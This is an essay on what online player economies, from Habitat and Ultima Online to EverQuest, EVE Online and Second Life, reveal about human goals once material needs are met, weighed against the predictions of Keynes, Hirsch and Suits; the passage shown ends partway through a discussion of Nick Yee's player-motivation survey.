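# What player economies reveal about human goals once material needs are met

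## Three predictions about life without need, 1930 to 1978

EVE Online is a space game that the Icelandic company CCP has run since 2003, and nearly all its players share one simulated galaxy. Characters never get hungry and cannot die permanently. When an enemy destroys the capsule a character flies in, the character wakes at once in a new body at a home station and loses only the implants in the old body and the effects of most drugs, according to EVE University's players' guide. A docked player can also get a free basic ship by pressing a button, any number of times, and EVE University says it comes with a mining laser.

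The people who own these characters still spend evenings gathering ore. According to EVE University, they fly to an asteroid, mine the ore, haul it away and refine it into minerals, which go into every ship and structure that players build. EVE Online's *Monthly Economic Report* (2026) for January shows that mining rose after some changes to the game, although mineral prices had fallen by about half in a year. More ore on the market may be part of the reason prices fell. According to the April report, two large battles helped push up the value of goods destroyed that month, while mining and production dropped.

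A player economy is the production, trade and ownership of goods among the players of an online world. The company that runs the world, its operator, has powers over that economy that no government has. Castronova (2003), in *On Virtual Economies*, pointed out that an operator can create or destroy any amount of any good at almost no cost. Even price controls could work in an online world, because the operator can remove the resulting shortages or surpluses by changing a number, while a government on Earth has to ration the shortages or buy up the surpluses. The scarcity in a player economy is therefore artificial scarcity, a limit that the operator could lift at almost no cost.

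Vili Lehdonvirta, an economic sociologist, said in the University of Sydney's *Economics for Orcs* (2014) that designers could solve a game's economic problem with a few keystrokes if they wanted to. He imagined a textbook economist taking charge of EVE, who gives every trader prices from the whole galaxy, then abolishes distance because it also makes trade less efficient. The result is a perfectly efficient galaxy the size of a point, which nobody would pay a subscription to visit.

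Player economies can help answer an old question about what people would want if they already had enough. Before any large online world existed, three writers gave answers specific enough to check. John Maynard Keynes worried in 1930 that people would not know what to do with themselves. Fred Hirsch argued in 1976 that they would compete for things that cannot be made plentiful. Bernard Suits thought in 1978 that they would play games.

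### Whose needs the game meets

"Enough" applies only to the character, and only to a minimum. Some survival games make characters eat, but in most large online worlds a character can go on existing, moving about and earning with no effort. Everything above that minimum can still be lost. A player whose ship is destroyed in EVE loses both the ship and the equipment fitted to it. PC Gamer's *EVE Online to implement grief counselling* reports that newcomers take this hard enough that the operator planned to counsel them after their first loss.

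The operator decides how much a player loses when a character dies. Until December 2014, a player who forgot to pay for a good enough spare body could lose weeks of training when the character died. CCP Terminus (2014), in *A new Era of Clones*, announced the end of that rule, partly because lost training felt to players like wasted subscription money and partly because the company wanted veterans to take more risks. The same notice announced an increase in the fee for moving a home station, from 5,400 to 100,000 units of the game's currency. The company still didn't want death to become trivial. CCP Terminus wrote that "Death is one of the most meaningful things a player can experience," and players could still lose their ships.

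Unlike the character, the player has a body, pays rent and has to be up in the morning. A player called Dinkle, who appears in Ohio State University's *What is going on on EVE Online* (2024), spends up to an hour before work catching up on messages about the game. After work, Dinkle logs in for two to three hours, though big battles go on all night.

Castronova modeled this as a problem of dividing up a day. A person has T hours, of which L go to paid work at a wage w, H go to the game at a price p per hour, and T − H − L go to everything else. The money left for other goods is wL − pH. An extra hour of play therefore costs money and takes time from work or everything else. In this model, more time or more money always leaves the person better off, but removing limits inside the game can leave them worse off. In a survey from the summer of 2001, about a third of the adult players of EverQuest,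 a fantasy world, spent more time there in a typical week than in paid work.

A player economy frees only one part of a person's life from material need, which falls well short of the condition Keynes, Hirsch and Suits had in mind. Someone who mines ore in a game for two hours after a day at the office may want something quite different from someone who doesn't have to work.

### Keynes and the fear of leisure

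Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, asked readers in the middle of a slump to think about life a hundred years later. His optimism predated the slump, since he had tried the essay out on small societies at Winchester and Cambridge in 1928 before expanding it into a lecture in Madrid.

Keynes's argument rests mostly on compound interest. Capital that grows by 2 per cent a year is about seven times as large after a century, and technical efficiency was improving by more than 1 per cent a year. Keynes predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be between four and eight times its 1930 level a century later. He concluded that, without important wars or much population growth, the economic problem, by which he meant the struggle for subsistence, would be solved or nearly solved.

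Keynes also had to allow for the possibility that people's wants would grow with their incomes, so he divided needs into two classes. We feel absolute needs, such as hunger, whatever other people have. Relative needs are the ones we feel only because satisfying them lifts us above our fellows. He thought the absolute needs could be satisfied, perhaps sooner than anyone expected, but conceded that the relative ones "may indeed be insatiable", because they rise as everyone gets richer. He did rather little with this concession, and it is the weakest point in the essay.

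The prospect of leisure frightened Keynes. He thought evolution had fitted human beings, "with all our impulses and deepest instincts", for getting a living, and that solving the economic problem would take away their traditional purpose within a few decades. He expected something like a general nervous breakdown. His evidence was the rich of his own day: well-to-do wives with no tasks they could enjoy, and people with independent incomes but no duties or ties, most of whom had in his view failed disastrously at finding what to do. This evidence is thin, because it covers one class in one period, as seen by an unsympathetic observer, and Keynes himself said that later generations would manage better.

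Keynes thought that, even with far more leisure, everybody would need to do some work to be contented for ages to come, and would be glad of small duties and routines. He therefore proposed three-hour shifts and a fifteen-hour week to share out the remaining work. He expected many people to keep chasing wealth blindly unless they found some substitute for it, but thought others would stop admiring them for it.

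The fifteen-hour week has not arrived. *Labor's Paradise Lost*, a Project Syndicate commentary, attributes this to distribution, arguing that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and that the well-off took most of the productivity gains after that. *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren*, also in Project Syndicate, calls the forecast very inaccurate. Lehdonvirta, however, thought Keynes looked about right on basic material needs in rich countries. These views are compatible, since incomes can rise as predicted without hours falling, either because the gains go to somebody else or because people with enough to eat want other things. Keynes's fear has therefore hardly been tested, because few people have gained the leisure he was afraid of.

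### Hirsch and the goods that growth cannot supply

The economist Fred Hirsch had an explanation for why people who have enough to eat keep working. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), he divided the economy into material goods, whose supply productivity can raise indefinitely, and positional goods. His definition of positional goods (quoted by his son Donald in the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche*) covers goods that are scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense and goods that get worse through crowding. The reference entry *positional economy* gives examples such as top jobs, pleasant places to live and front seats at the opera. As a country gets richer, more of what people want is positional. In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, Hirsch held that no amount of growth can satisfy desires for distinction, exclusive access and positions of leadership.

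Suppose five players own ships of strength 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and the player with the strongest ship commands the fleet. If the operator doubles the strength of every ship, all five players can mine twice as much ore, but their ranking stays the same and the same player is in command. Now suppose the weakest player, whose ship is at 20 after the doubling, works all winter to raise it to 110. That player moves from fifth place to first and the other four each drop one place, so the places gained equal the places lost. If the other four then do the same work and add 90 each, the old ranking returns, and all five have spent a winter working without changing their rank.

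The meaning of "positional good" has since drifted. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, argues that Hirsch meant goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, and that this idea is different from some later ones and more useful. A house with a harbour view is in fixed supply on Earth, but its owner may value it only for the view. A game's operator can give every player a copy of that house, but can't give every player first place. This report therefore uses "positional good" to mean a good that people value because others have less of it, which is the part of Hirsch's theory that should survive in a world where anything can be copied.

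It is unclear how general the theory is. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, accepted that some goods have an inherently limited supply but thought Hirsch took the idea in a needlessly gloomy direction. Not everyone can go to Harvard, but a person can get a good education elsewhere. The theory's timing is also in doubt. In *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), a Harvard Crimson reviewer understood Hirsch as saying that people turn to status once food, shelter and clothing are easy to come by. But another of Hirsch's sons, Philip Hirsch, who had worked for years in rural Southeast Asia, wrote in biographical notes from the University of Ferrara that competition over education may go back further there than in Europe or North America, which does not fit neatly with levels of development. If that is right, rivalry can begin before material needs are met. Finding it in a game would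 then show that it continues once those needs are gone, but not that it takes their place.

Philip Hirsch also mentioned the absurd price that the region's new rich paid for golf club membership. He thought the price had little to do with the pleasure of hitting a ball into a hole, which was the pleasure that interested Suits.

### Suits and the unnecessary obstacle

Bernard Suits, a philosopher at the University of Waterloo in Canada, spent more than a decade trying to define a game. His book *The Grasshopper* (1978) is a mock-Platonic dialogue in which Aesop's grasshopper would rather starve than give up playing. According to the New Statesman (2019), it is also a reply to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that games have no single feature in common. Suits thought they did, and he also claimed that people with every need met would spend their lives playing games.

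The definition has four parts, which Suits (1973), in *The Elements of Sport*, sets out one by one. In golf they look like this:

- The goal is a state of affairs that one can describe without mentioning the game: the ball is in the hole.
- The permitted means are strokes with a club.
- The rules forbid more efficient means, such as carrying the ball to the hole and dropping it in.
- The lusory attitude (from the Latin *ludus*, game) is the golfer's acceptance of those rules just because they make golf possible.

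Suits's short definition of playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Mitchell complains in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper* that writers on games who cite Suits's book rarely get beyond that phrase. Suits called the definition only approximately accurate, and it leaves out the reason for accepting the obstacles.

Suits (1967) concluded in *What Is a Game?* that a definition of games must include the player's reason for accepting the rules, because two simpler definitions had failed. The first was that players choose inefficient means. Golf seemed to fit, since nobody who merely wanted a ball in a hole would walk several hundred yards away and hit it with a stick. But a golfer's end is to get the ball in with as few strokes as possible, and good golfers pursue that end very efficiently. The second definition was that a game is an activity in which the rules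 are part of the end. This would also cover someone who tries to prevent a murder but refuses on principle to kill the murderer, which is not a game. That person accepts the rule for a moral reason, while the golfer accepts it for the sake of playing golf.

A dialogue in the 1973 paper illustrates the same point with two travellers. Smith is going from A to C for a concert when he learns that a rule forbids the quick route through B, so he starts a petition against the rule. Jones, on the same road, refuses to sign because he is racing Robinson to C, and his goal is to get there first without going through B.

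Suits argued that people play games because games let them use capacities for which ordinary life has little or no room. A good golf swing, for example, is useless outside golf. He thought games of pure chance instead supply hope and fear to people who are bored, who sound rather like Keynes's idle rich. He also noticed that the rules have to forbid enough to keep the game from falling apart, but not so much that nobody can play it.

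### What each would look like in a player economy

If Keynes's fear was sound, players with free ships and endless lives should log in, find nothing pressing to do and drift away. His milder forecast was that people would find themselves small jobs, and an evening's mining looks a lot like one. Dinkle's two to three hours are close to Keynes's three-hour shift, though they come on top of a day's work. Idleness barely shows up in a game, because bored players leave and the operator's figures cover those who stayed. EVE's players are also unusual. Ohio State University describes them as extremely driven, and many have done very well outside the game. Busy players are therefore weak evidence against Keynes's fear.

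Hirsch's theory predicts that players will compete for rank. They should keep spending effort and money on titles, territory and rare possessions, however generous the operator is with everything else. The theory can be tested more sharply when an operator makes a rare item common without changing what it does, because the item's owners should then value it less.

If Suits is right, we should expect to find players who turn down shortcuts, or add restrictions of their own, when there is no prize for it and nobody is watching. Castronova put this idea into an economic model in which a player's satisfaction is S = aR − b(C − W)², where R is the reward, C is how hard the game is, W is the difficulty that suits this player, and a and b are positive weights. With a and b both 1 and W at 5, raising the difficulty from 1 to 5 adds as much satisfaction as 16 extra units of reward. Raising it again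 from 5 to 9 removes that gain. People will pay to have a constraint imposed on them, up to a point. The formula assumes that players like some difficulty but doesn't explain why, which was Suits's question.

These motives are hard to tell apart from the outside. If Smith petitioned CCP to fill every hold in EVE with free ore and asked players to sign, a miner who only wants minerals would sign. A miner who likes mining for its own sake would refuse, but so would one who is ahead of the others and would lose that lead. Secretly offering free ore to one player would better separate competitors from those who enjoy mining, since the competitor should take it and the player who enjoys mining should not. This test still wouldn't isolate Lehdonvirta's explanation. He thought a game's economy mainly serves to hold its players together, through trade and reliance on one another's work. A miner who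 logs in for the company of other players might take the free ore and still come back the next evening.

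## Online worlds with and without scarcity, 1986 to 2003

Online worlds began as text. Castronova traces them to 1979, when Richard Bartle and Roy Trubshaw built a game similar to Dungeons and Dragons that many people could enter from linked terminals. In 1985, Lucasfilm Games began work on Habitat, the first online world with pictures. Its players used the Commodore 64, a cheap home computer, to steer cartoon figures that the designers called avatars around some 20,000 linked places.

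### Habitat's free money

Habitat gave each new avatar 2,000 tokens and added 100 on every day its player logged in, according to its designers Morningstar and Farmer in *The Lessons of Lucasfilm's Habitat* (1990). Vending machines created goods from nothing, and pawn machines bought them back. In notes from 1988, republished in *Recovering a Lost Document* (2026), Farmer called the economy a minor issue and wrote that nearly all active players had plenty of tokens.

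A pricing mistake then made a few players much richer. One machine sold dolls for 75 tokens and another sold crystal balls for 18,000, while a pawn machine across town paid 100 for a doll and 30,000 for a crystal ball. A player who started with 2,000 tokens and could carry enough dolls would have been able to buy a crystal ball after eight trips. Several players went back and forth for hours, and by morning the world held five times as many tokens as the day before. At least three avatars had hundreds of thousands of tokens each, and their owners used the money to run treasure hunts for everyone else.

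Heads were the good that did shoot up in price. Habitat had about 200 styles, but new players could choose from only about 30. Players got unique heads as prizes or gifts from the operator, or bought them at high prices. This looks like Hirsch's competition for rank, but the head was also the only obvious way to change an avatar's looks, so some buyers may just have wanted a face they liked.

Players also made up a game that Suits would have recognised. One magic wand only made its victim jump and shout "Hah!", and the joke soon wore off. Players then agreed on a duel with two wands and a judge. The first to hit the other three times won. Nobody at Lucasfilm had planned the game, and there was no prize.

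Farmer roughly estimated that at least half the users were passive and accounted for perhaps a fifth of the time online. They collected their 100 tokens, read their mail and the weekly newspaper, and left. The newspaper's editor spent 20 to 40 hours a week on it, and some issues ran to 50 pages. He quit when a new publisher brought it out late and wanted it shorter. Keynes had expected that some people would not know what to do and that others would be glad of a duty.

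This evidence comes from a pilot group of about 400 people. About a quarter of them were staff of the online service, with free accounts or free hours, and the editor also had a free account. Everyone else paid 8 cents a minute, so an evening in Habitat was expensive for most people even though tokens were plentiful there. One player left after spending $270 in a month on about 57 hours of play.

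### Worlds where nothing was scarce

Some later worlds went further than Habitat and did away with prices. *Virtual Worlds* (Castronova 2001) described a first generation of avatar chat worlds that anyone could enter for free. The first on the internet, Worlds Chat, opened in the spring of 1995. Users could make any number of avatars, all with equal abilities, and could build without limit. In one of these worlds, Alpha World, hundreds of thousands of users turned an empty plain into a vast city.

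According to Castronova, companies lost interest in these worlds, and by 2001 most had closed or relied on private contributions. Meanwhile, several hundred thousand people were paying a monthly fee for worlds where they had to work for nearly everything. He thought scarcity was the only major difference between the two kinds of world, and summed up his view in the heading "Scarcity is Fun".

Disk space was scarce in LambdaMOO, a well-known text world that ran on a single server in the 1990s. In an essay excerpted in P2P Foundation's *Ludocapitalism and the Scarcity in Gaming Worlds*, the critic Steven Shaviro recalls that a bureaucracy allocated the space, rather than a market. This shortage came from the hardware, unlike the shortages that designers created in the worlds people paid for.

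### Ultima Online, faucets and sinks

Ultima Online, a game set in a medieval world, opened in September 1997 and cost about $10 a month. *The In-game Economics of Ultima Online* (Simpson, 1999) was the first detailed analysis of its economy. Simpson wrote it while working at Origin, the company that ran the game. Characters needed food only for healing. Simpson wrote that if a designer made characters eat to stay alive, players would object that they could get that from real life. The same players would spend hours hunting monsters, mining ore and sewing shirts.

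Goods and money enter a game world through faucets and leave it through sinks, which Simpson called drains. Monsters that carry gold are a faucet, while swords that wear out and the fees shopkeepers collect for houses are sinks. If more comes in than goes out, goods and money pile up and lose value.

Ultima Online's designers had seen this inflation in other worlds and tried to prevent it with a closed loop, in which a fixed stock of raw materials circulated. Creating a sword might take two units of metal from a central bank, and creating a rabbit might take two units of fur and one of meat. When the sword broke or somebody used up the rabbit, the units went back to the bank for reuse.

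Players broke the loop by keeping things. One character had more than ten thousand identical shirts at home. Suppose the world contains 1,000 units of wool, and players shear 50 units a day but wear out or throw away only 10 units' worth of shirts. Forty units a day then stop circulating, and after 25 days there is no wool left for new sheep. Another 1,000 units would last only another 25 days. The designers kept adding resources, but Simpson reports that these went straight into storage too. Monsters and their treasure stopped appearing, and players complained that the world had become boring.

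The designers eventually removed the loop. New resources were created from nothing at a fairly steady rate, and whatever players destroyed was gone for good. In the wool example, adding 50 units a day keeps the sheep coming and the hoard growing by 40 units a day indefinitely. Simpson found the same result in the game, where the animals came back but shirts kept accumulating on the servers.

Players in Ultima Online made so many shirts because each one improved their tailoring skill, whether or not anybody wanted the shirt. Raph Koster, the game's original lead designer, thought this made no economic sense. In *The evolution of UO's economy*, he recalled that every crafter in the game was losing money at the same time, gladly trading gold for skill points that gave them little more than a label next to their name. The gold went to the people who gathered materials, then to hoarders, who kept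 it.

Ultima Online's designers planned a living ecology in which wolves hunted rabbits, and a dragon that ran out of deer might attack a village. A popular account confuses two separate failures of this plan. In *Did players destroy the UO ecology?*, Koster corrected an article based on the memories of Richard Garriott, the creator of the Ultima games. The company switched off the animals' hunting behaviour because constantly searching for food and finding paths to it took too much computing power. The ecology collapsed for a different reason, which was that players hoarded resources. In *UO's resource system, part 2*, Koster explains that players had stored so much fur that the game's resource bank could not make more deer and rabbits. He also admitted that any extra animals would have starved, so the design itself was also flawed.

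Koster came to think the closed loop was basically a mistake. He argued in *UO's resource system, part 3* (2006) that real resources are practically infinite for most purposes, and that "it is local scarcity that is interesting." Ore that is common in one valley and absent from the next gives people a reason to travel and trade, even if the world as a whole never runs out.

### What Ultima Online's players did with plenty

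In the game's first months, players found a bug that let them copy gold. The worlds already open filled up with copied gold, and for a while people there bartered or gave things away. Worlds that opened after the bug was fixed never had this surplus. Comparing the older and newer worlds is better than comparing either with the chat worlds, because the older and newer worlds had the same rules and some were richer.

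Simpson observed more castles and other expensive things in the flooded worlds, but these worlds didn't seem to attract players more, and many players moved to fresher ones. He thought most players want a challenge, which disappears once they can buy whatever they need from a vendor. But he gives no player counts, and some people may have moved to get a good plot of land, since the rich worlds were also the oldest and the designers limited the supply of housing. One designer told him that the counterfeiting had destroyed the experiment, and nobody knew how well the original economy would have worked.

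To take the gold out of circulation, the staff held a single auction of a special red hair dye. The dye only coloured hair, but players queued for hours and guards had to stop fights. A special blue suit of armour worked less well because it outraged players who made armour for a living and could not make it in blue.

Making goods cheap could also hurt players. In 2001 the operator changed the rules to make magical ingredients easier to find, and leather, boards and arrows became plentiful too. In *UO's Economy, Part II*, a comment from the game's team, Vex (2001) acknowledged that this hit the players who gathered these goods heavily. Although their characters were in no danger of starving, these players had lost their customers and possibly their reason to gather.

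But the same players fought hard against some limits. They didn't want their belongings to decay faster, and Simpson judged taxes and upkeep fees on houses politically impossible. Many used macros, programs that repeat mouse clicks, to do the sewing for them. Unlike Suits's golfer, who wants to play the course himself, those players wanted the skill, and perhaps the standing that came with it, without the work.

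### EverQuest in figures

EverQuest opened in March 1999 and was harsher to beginners. Castronova's first avatars in its world, Norrath, killed rats to pay for food and water, and one could not afford a tunic. He did better when he created a healer, and strangers kept walking up and typing "heal me".

Castronova wanted to measure this economy as if Norrath were a country. On 17 August 2001 he put a survey on his website and announced it on two EverQuest bulletin boards. He had 3,619 responses in about 48 hours. He knew that people who read such boards are keener than the average player, so he counted avatars on the servers and weighted the answers to match the true spread of experience levels. The weighting made little difference, but it could not have removed all the bias, because board readers who fill in a survey are probably keener than other players at the same level.

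After weighting, respondents spent 28.9 hours in Norrath in a typical week. Their average age was 24, and fewer than 8 per cent were women. A fifth agreed that they lived in Norrath and only travelled outside it, and 22 per cent would have spent all their time there if they could. About a third of adults spent more hours in the game than in paid work, but this finding needs some care because many respondents were students, and any adult without a job who played at all would be counted.

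Castronova calculated an hourly wage from what avatars owned. For each hour they had been played, avatars had another 319 platinum pieces, Norrath's currency, in cash and equipment. Players were selling platinum for dollars against the operator's wishes, at an average of $0.01072 a piece, so an hour of play was worth about $3.42. The same people earned $20.74 an hour at their jobs, and those who said they lived in Norrath earned $17.57. He subtracted $3.42 from $17.57 and suggested that an hour in Norrath gave a resident $14.15 worth of enjoyment. That assumes the resident could have worked another hour instead, but someone with a fixed working week who plays after dinner gives up television or sleep.

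His most quoted figure is output per head. In auctions of whole accounts, buyers appeared to pay about $13 for each level of an avatar's experience. From that price and the speed at which players gained levels, he estimated that Norrath produced about $135 million a year, or $2,266 a head, roughly the same as Russia. That comparison depends mostly on whom one counts, because he divided the total by the 60,000 or so people online at an average moment. Dividing it by EverQuest's 400,000 or so subscribers gives around $340. The survey and the auctions still show that people were making things that others would pay for.

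Prices in Norrath kept falling because equipment never wore out and nothing else removed it from the economy. An index of 29 goods dropped by 29 per cent between the last quarter of 2000 and the third quarter of 2001, so an hour's hunting bought more and more. Castronova noted that this would be good news on Earth, but some players were unhappy that the game was getting easier.

### The puzzle of puzzles

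Two years later Castronova argued that this discontent posed a problem for economic theory. Economists usually assume that people want more than they can have and that loosening a limit can only help them, so they will pay to have limits removed. Jigsaw puzzles are an exception. Nobody would pay for one with two pieces, but many people would pay for a harder one with a hundred, and very few would want one with 900 billion. Up to a point, people pay more for a tighter constraint, which Castronova called the "puzzle of puzzles".

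To solve it he assumed that people want to feel happy, that overcoming a challenge makes them happy if it is neither too easy nor too hard, and that at equal difficulty they prefer the larger reward. The formula for satisfaction that came up in connection with Suits expresses these assumptions:

S = aR − b(C − W)²

S is satisfaction per hour of play, R is again the reward, C is the challenge, W is the player's ideal challenge, and a and b are weights. Because the gap between C and W is squared, a game that is too easy reduces satisfaction as much as one that is too hard by the same amount, and large gaps reduce it far more than small ones.

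Take a player whose ideal challenge is 6, with a reward of 10, a = 1 and b = 0.5:

| Challenge C | Gap from the ideal (C − W) | Lost satisfaction 0.5(C − W)² | Satisfaction S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 12.5 | −2.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 9 | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

For this player, the easiest game is worse than no game, even though it gives the same reward as the others. Raising the challenge from 1 to 6 adds 12.5 units of satisfaction, so the player should be willing to pay something for the harder game.

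Castronova then asked how a player would divide time between two games, A and B. He gave total utility as

U = S_A ln(H_A) + S_B ln(H_B)

where H_A and H_B are the hours spent in each game and ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm rises ever more slowly, which stands for boredom: the tenth hour of a game adds less than the second. Suppose the player has 20 hours, game A has a challenge of 6 and game B a challenge of 9, so that S is 10 and 5.5. At the best division, one more minute adds the same utility in either game, which means 10/H_A = 5.5/H_B. Hours are then in proportion to satisfaction. Game A gets 20 × 10/15.5, about 12.9 hours, and game B gets the other 7.1. The player doesn't abandon the harder game, because a change is welcome.

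In theory, this resolves the puzzle, because a game's challenge determines how much each hour of play is worth to the player. Castronova even suggested treating a job as another game with its own challenges and rewards, in which case people would divide their week between work and EverQuest as they would between two games.

The mathematics fails for the dullest game in the table, where S is −2.5. Utility rises without limit as the hours in that game shrink towards zero, because the logarithm of a tiny number is hugely negative. The obvious fix is to assume that nobody plays a game with negative satisfaction. A more serious problem is that, in the model, a big enough reward makes up for any amount of boredom. A game with a challenge of 1 and a reward of 22.5 also gives an S of 10, so this player would spend 12.9 hours on it as well. Hours of play therefore don't show whether the player enjoyed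 the challenge or the reward, and the use of macros in Ultima Online suggests that for some players it was the reward.

The formula also needs a separate W for each person. Habitat's designers learned this when they spent weeks building a treasure hunt that they expected to last for days. Its level of challenge was about right for only one player, who found the crucial clue within 15 minutes and finished in about eight hours, before many of the others had worked out how to start.

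### How far the comparison goes

The chat worlds and EverQuest differed in much more than scarcity. EverQuest had monsters, quests and levels, a large company behind it, and a reason for players to need a healer. Castronova explained its appeal in several ways. He wrote that constraints make achievement possible, which is close to Suits's view, and that prestige depends on having the most powerful weapons in the world, which is Hirsch's argument. He added that players who don't team up have a harder time, which would fit Lehdonvirta's view that a game's economy mainly holds people together. A world with scarcity offers achievement, prestige and company all at once, so its success cannot show which of them attracted people.

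In the essay that the P2P Foundation excerpted, Shaviro discusses the writer Julian Dibbell's idea that people who have grown up with scarcity may have learned to need it, as the body learned to breathe oxygen. If so, players who pay for worlds with shortages are acting out of habit, and their grandchildren might not share it. The evidence from these years can't rule this out, because every player came from a world of scarcity.

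The chat worlds failed commercially, which is weaker evidence than it looks that people won't stay in a world without scarcity. Shaviro points out that nobody can charge for what is plentiful and costs almost nothing to make, so a world of free materials would have struggled to earn money even if its users loved it. Hundreds of thousands of people did help to build Alpha World. Later, Second Life made a business of letting its users build, and Minecraft, whose creative mode gives players unlimited blocks, became one of the best-selling video games ever made. Sales figures don't separate creative mode from survival mode, in which players must gather everything. Even so, Minecraft's success makes it hard to argue that people won't stay where materials are free, since building something like a cathedral may be challenging enough without having to gather the stone.

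More scarcity does not always make a game more fun, either. Ultima Online's goods were scarcest when the bank ran dry, and players hated it because there was nothing left to hunt. Koster says in *Does a virtual economy affect player retention?* that players left when hoarding kept goods from appearing, and that they also left sooner when copied gold and goods flooded a game. This fits the hump in Castronova's formula if C means an obstacle a player can get past, which an empty forest is not.

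The formula does not account for who chose the challenge. In Habitat, a wand that could teleport other people cost only 1,000 tokens and never ran out, and thieves used it on their victims to take their things. Farmer limited the number of charges, and many players were outraged at the rule change. A Greek Orthodox priest also founded a popular church in Habitat, the Order of the Holy Walnut, whose members could not carry weapons, steal or fight. Both rules took powers away from players. If they made play harder by the same amount, the formula would give two players with the same W the same S, even if one was limited by the operator and the other had chosen to join the church.

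Monthly subscriptions to Ultima Online don't show whether players wanted each of its many obstacles. Players could leave whenever they liked, but they had accepted the world as a whole and kept arguing about individual rules.

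## What players bought, earned and said they wanted, 1996 to 2017

Purchases of single items, such as hats, are better evidence of what players specifically wanted than subscriptions, which cover a whole world. In Second Life, which the American company Linden Lab opened in 2003, users made most of the goods and sold them to one another for Linden dollars, at about 260 to the US dollar. The company set no quests or levels. Users could copy many goods instantly and for free, and keep as many as they liked.

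### What still sold in Second Life

*Everyday Economics* (Ross, 2011), a thesis based on 30 interviews with Second Life users and more than two years of visits, describes people who had far more things than they could keep track of. One inventory could hold 20,000 items. When a designer gave away an outfit, Ross copied it for friends, who copied it for their own friends. A few days later, another friend sent Ross the same outfit as a present. A woman who had married in Second Life recalled her presents as "fish shoes dog" but had forgotten who gave them. Ross thought time was the only resource users were short of.

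People still bought things. Bakshy, Simmons and colleagues (2010), in *The Social Dynamics of Economic Activity in a Virtual World*, used Linden Lab's records to count about 29 million free transfers and 36 million paid ones in April 2009. Engadget (2009) reported company figures of nearly $50 million a month in trade between users. Copying didn't drive every price to zero, partly because buyers usually couldn't copy the best-made goods or pass them on. Sellers chose this artificial scarcity for their own goods, using software that the operator provided.

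Land was scarce because each plot used a share of the capacity of Linden Lab's servers, which cost money to run. Lapham's Quarterly lists real estate as Second Life's biggest industry in 2009, although no avatar needed shelter. Some people wanted a place to put things that mattered to them. Five of the people Ross interviewed could connect particular objects with important people in their lives, and all five displayed those objects on land they owned or rented. A user called Mangas kept a piano from his virtual wife in his front room.

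Users also spent heavily on their avatars' appearance, which accounted for 62 per cent of spending in a survey, *Profile of a Spanish Second Life resident*. Yet free clothes were everywhere, and established users pressed them on newcomers. "Gotta look good, or at least decent, or you won't make friends," one of them told Ross. Another user refused the gifts because he didn't care how his avatar looked. If free clothes were enough to look decent, people who paid for better ones may have wanted to stand out or just liked nicer clothes.

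Players often used goods as a reason to spend time together. During one visit, a host brought out a dancing cow that played music, and gave everyone a copy of it. One guest then handed round giant lollipops, and another handed round squid hats. Bakshy and colleagues found that 39 per cent of free transfers took place between friends, compared with 7 per cent of paid ones. They also found that in 41 per cent of first purchases from a seller, a friend of the buyer had already bought there, though this may be because friends have similar tastes.

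Many shopkeepers in Second Life weren't trying to get rich. Vivian Tei, who ran a small boutique, kept no accounts and was content if sales covered her costs. She made her stock with her business partner and enjoyed both the work and the company. In April 2009 the median seller took in 350 Linden dollars, about $1.35, while each of the top 1 per cent took in roughly $1,300 or more. Most of these shops resemble the small duties that Keynes expected people to be glad to have. But one user, Jill, enjoyed winning free goods in lotteries so much more than owning them that she left the packages unopened.

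Malaby (2007), in *Gameness of Second Life and the Persistence of Scarcity*, objected to calling Second Life a "post-scarcity economy". He argued that making and moving goods had become very cheap, but trust and skill remained scarce because both take time to build. People also convert one resource into another. For example, someone might learn to build furniture and give a few pieces to neighbours, who later become customers. Because goods were so cheap, Malaby expected trust and skill to matter more there than in most offline economies.

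Malaby's scarcity differs from Hirsch's because one person can gain without making others worse off. Ten users can all benefit from learning to build furniture, but only one can be the best builder. Malaby did see how competition might return, warning in a passage quoted in P2P Foundation's *The persistence of scarcity in virtual worlds* that people who had accumulated interests might start to exclude others. He gave no measurements to support his argument about Second Life, but the argument would explain why people with unlimited clothes still valued a friend who would spend an evening with them.

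Lehdonvirta's *Virtual item sales as a revenue model* (2009) analysed examples from 14 online services and sorted the attributes that lead people to buy virtual goods into functional, hedonic and social ones. Engadget's *Why do people buy virtual goods in MMOs* (2009) gives speed and teleportation as examples of functional attributes. Its hedonic examples include an item's looks, sound and connection to the world's story, and its social example is the prestige of owning something rare. One item can have all three kinds of attribute. A piano, for example, plays music, looks handsome and may impress the neighbours.

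The piano is a positional good only because its rarity brings prestige, and a 2025 change that made some Counter-Strike items more common tested that kind of prestige. Lehdonvirta doesn't rank the attributes in his classification by importance, but in his dissertation, *Virtual Consumption* (2009), he argued that people buy virtual goods mainly for social reasons and for pleasure, not because of addiction or manipulation by marketers. *The Avatar's new clothes*, which draws on interviews with 32 players of the battle game League of Legends, also finds social and pleasure-seeking motives for buying items that give no competitive advantage.

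### What players said they wanted

Asking players directly should help separate these motives. Richard Bartle, who helped build the first text world, made an early attempt in *Hearts, Clubs, Diamonds, Spades* (1996). He drew on a long argument about what people wanted from one British text world. The argument was among experienced players, about 15 of whom did most of the talking.

Bartle arranged their answers along two lines. One runs from an interest in the world to an interest in other players, and the other from acting on things to interacting with them. The four combinations give his four player types:

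- Achievers act on the world, for instance by piling up treasure or levels.
- Explorers interact with the world and want to find out how it works.
- Socialisers interact with other players and use the game as a place to talk.
- Killers act on other players, usually by attacking them.

In Bartle's scheme, an achiever at an asteroid in EVE would count the ore, an explorer would work out which rocks yield most, a socialiser would chat to the other miners and a killer would blow up their ships. The scheme was a sensible conjecture from people who knew one game very well, but Bartle hadn't measured any players. It also implies that players who care more about the game world care less about the other people in it.

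Nick Yee tested this in *Motivations for Play in Online Games* (2006). He had about 3,000 players of online role-playing games rate 40 statements about why they played, some of which he based on Bartle's types. He applied factor analysis to their ratings, a method for finding groups of answers that tend to rise and fall together. If people who care about rare equipment also tend to care about levelling quickly, the method groups both answers as signs of one underlying motive.

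Yee found ten motives in three broad groups:

| Group | Motives |
|---|---|
| Achievement | advancement, game mechanics, competition |
| Social | socialising, relationships, teamwork |
| Immersion | discovery, role-playing, customisation, escapism |

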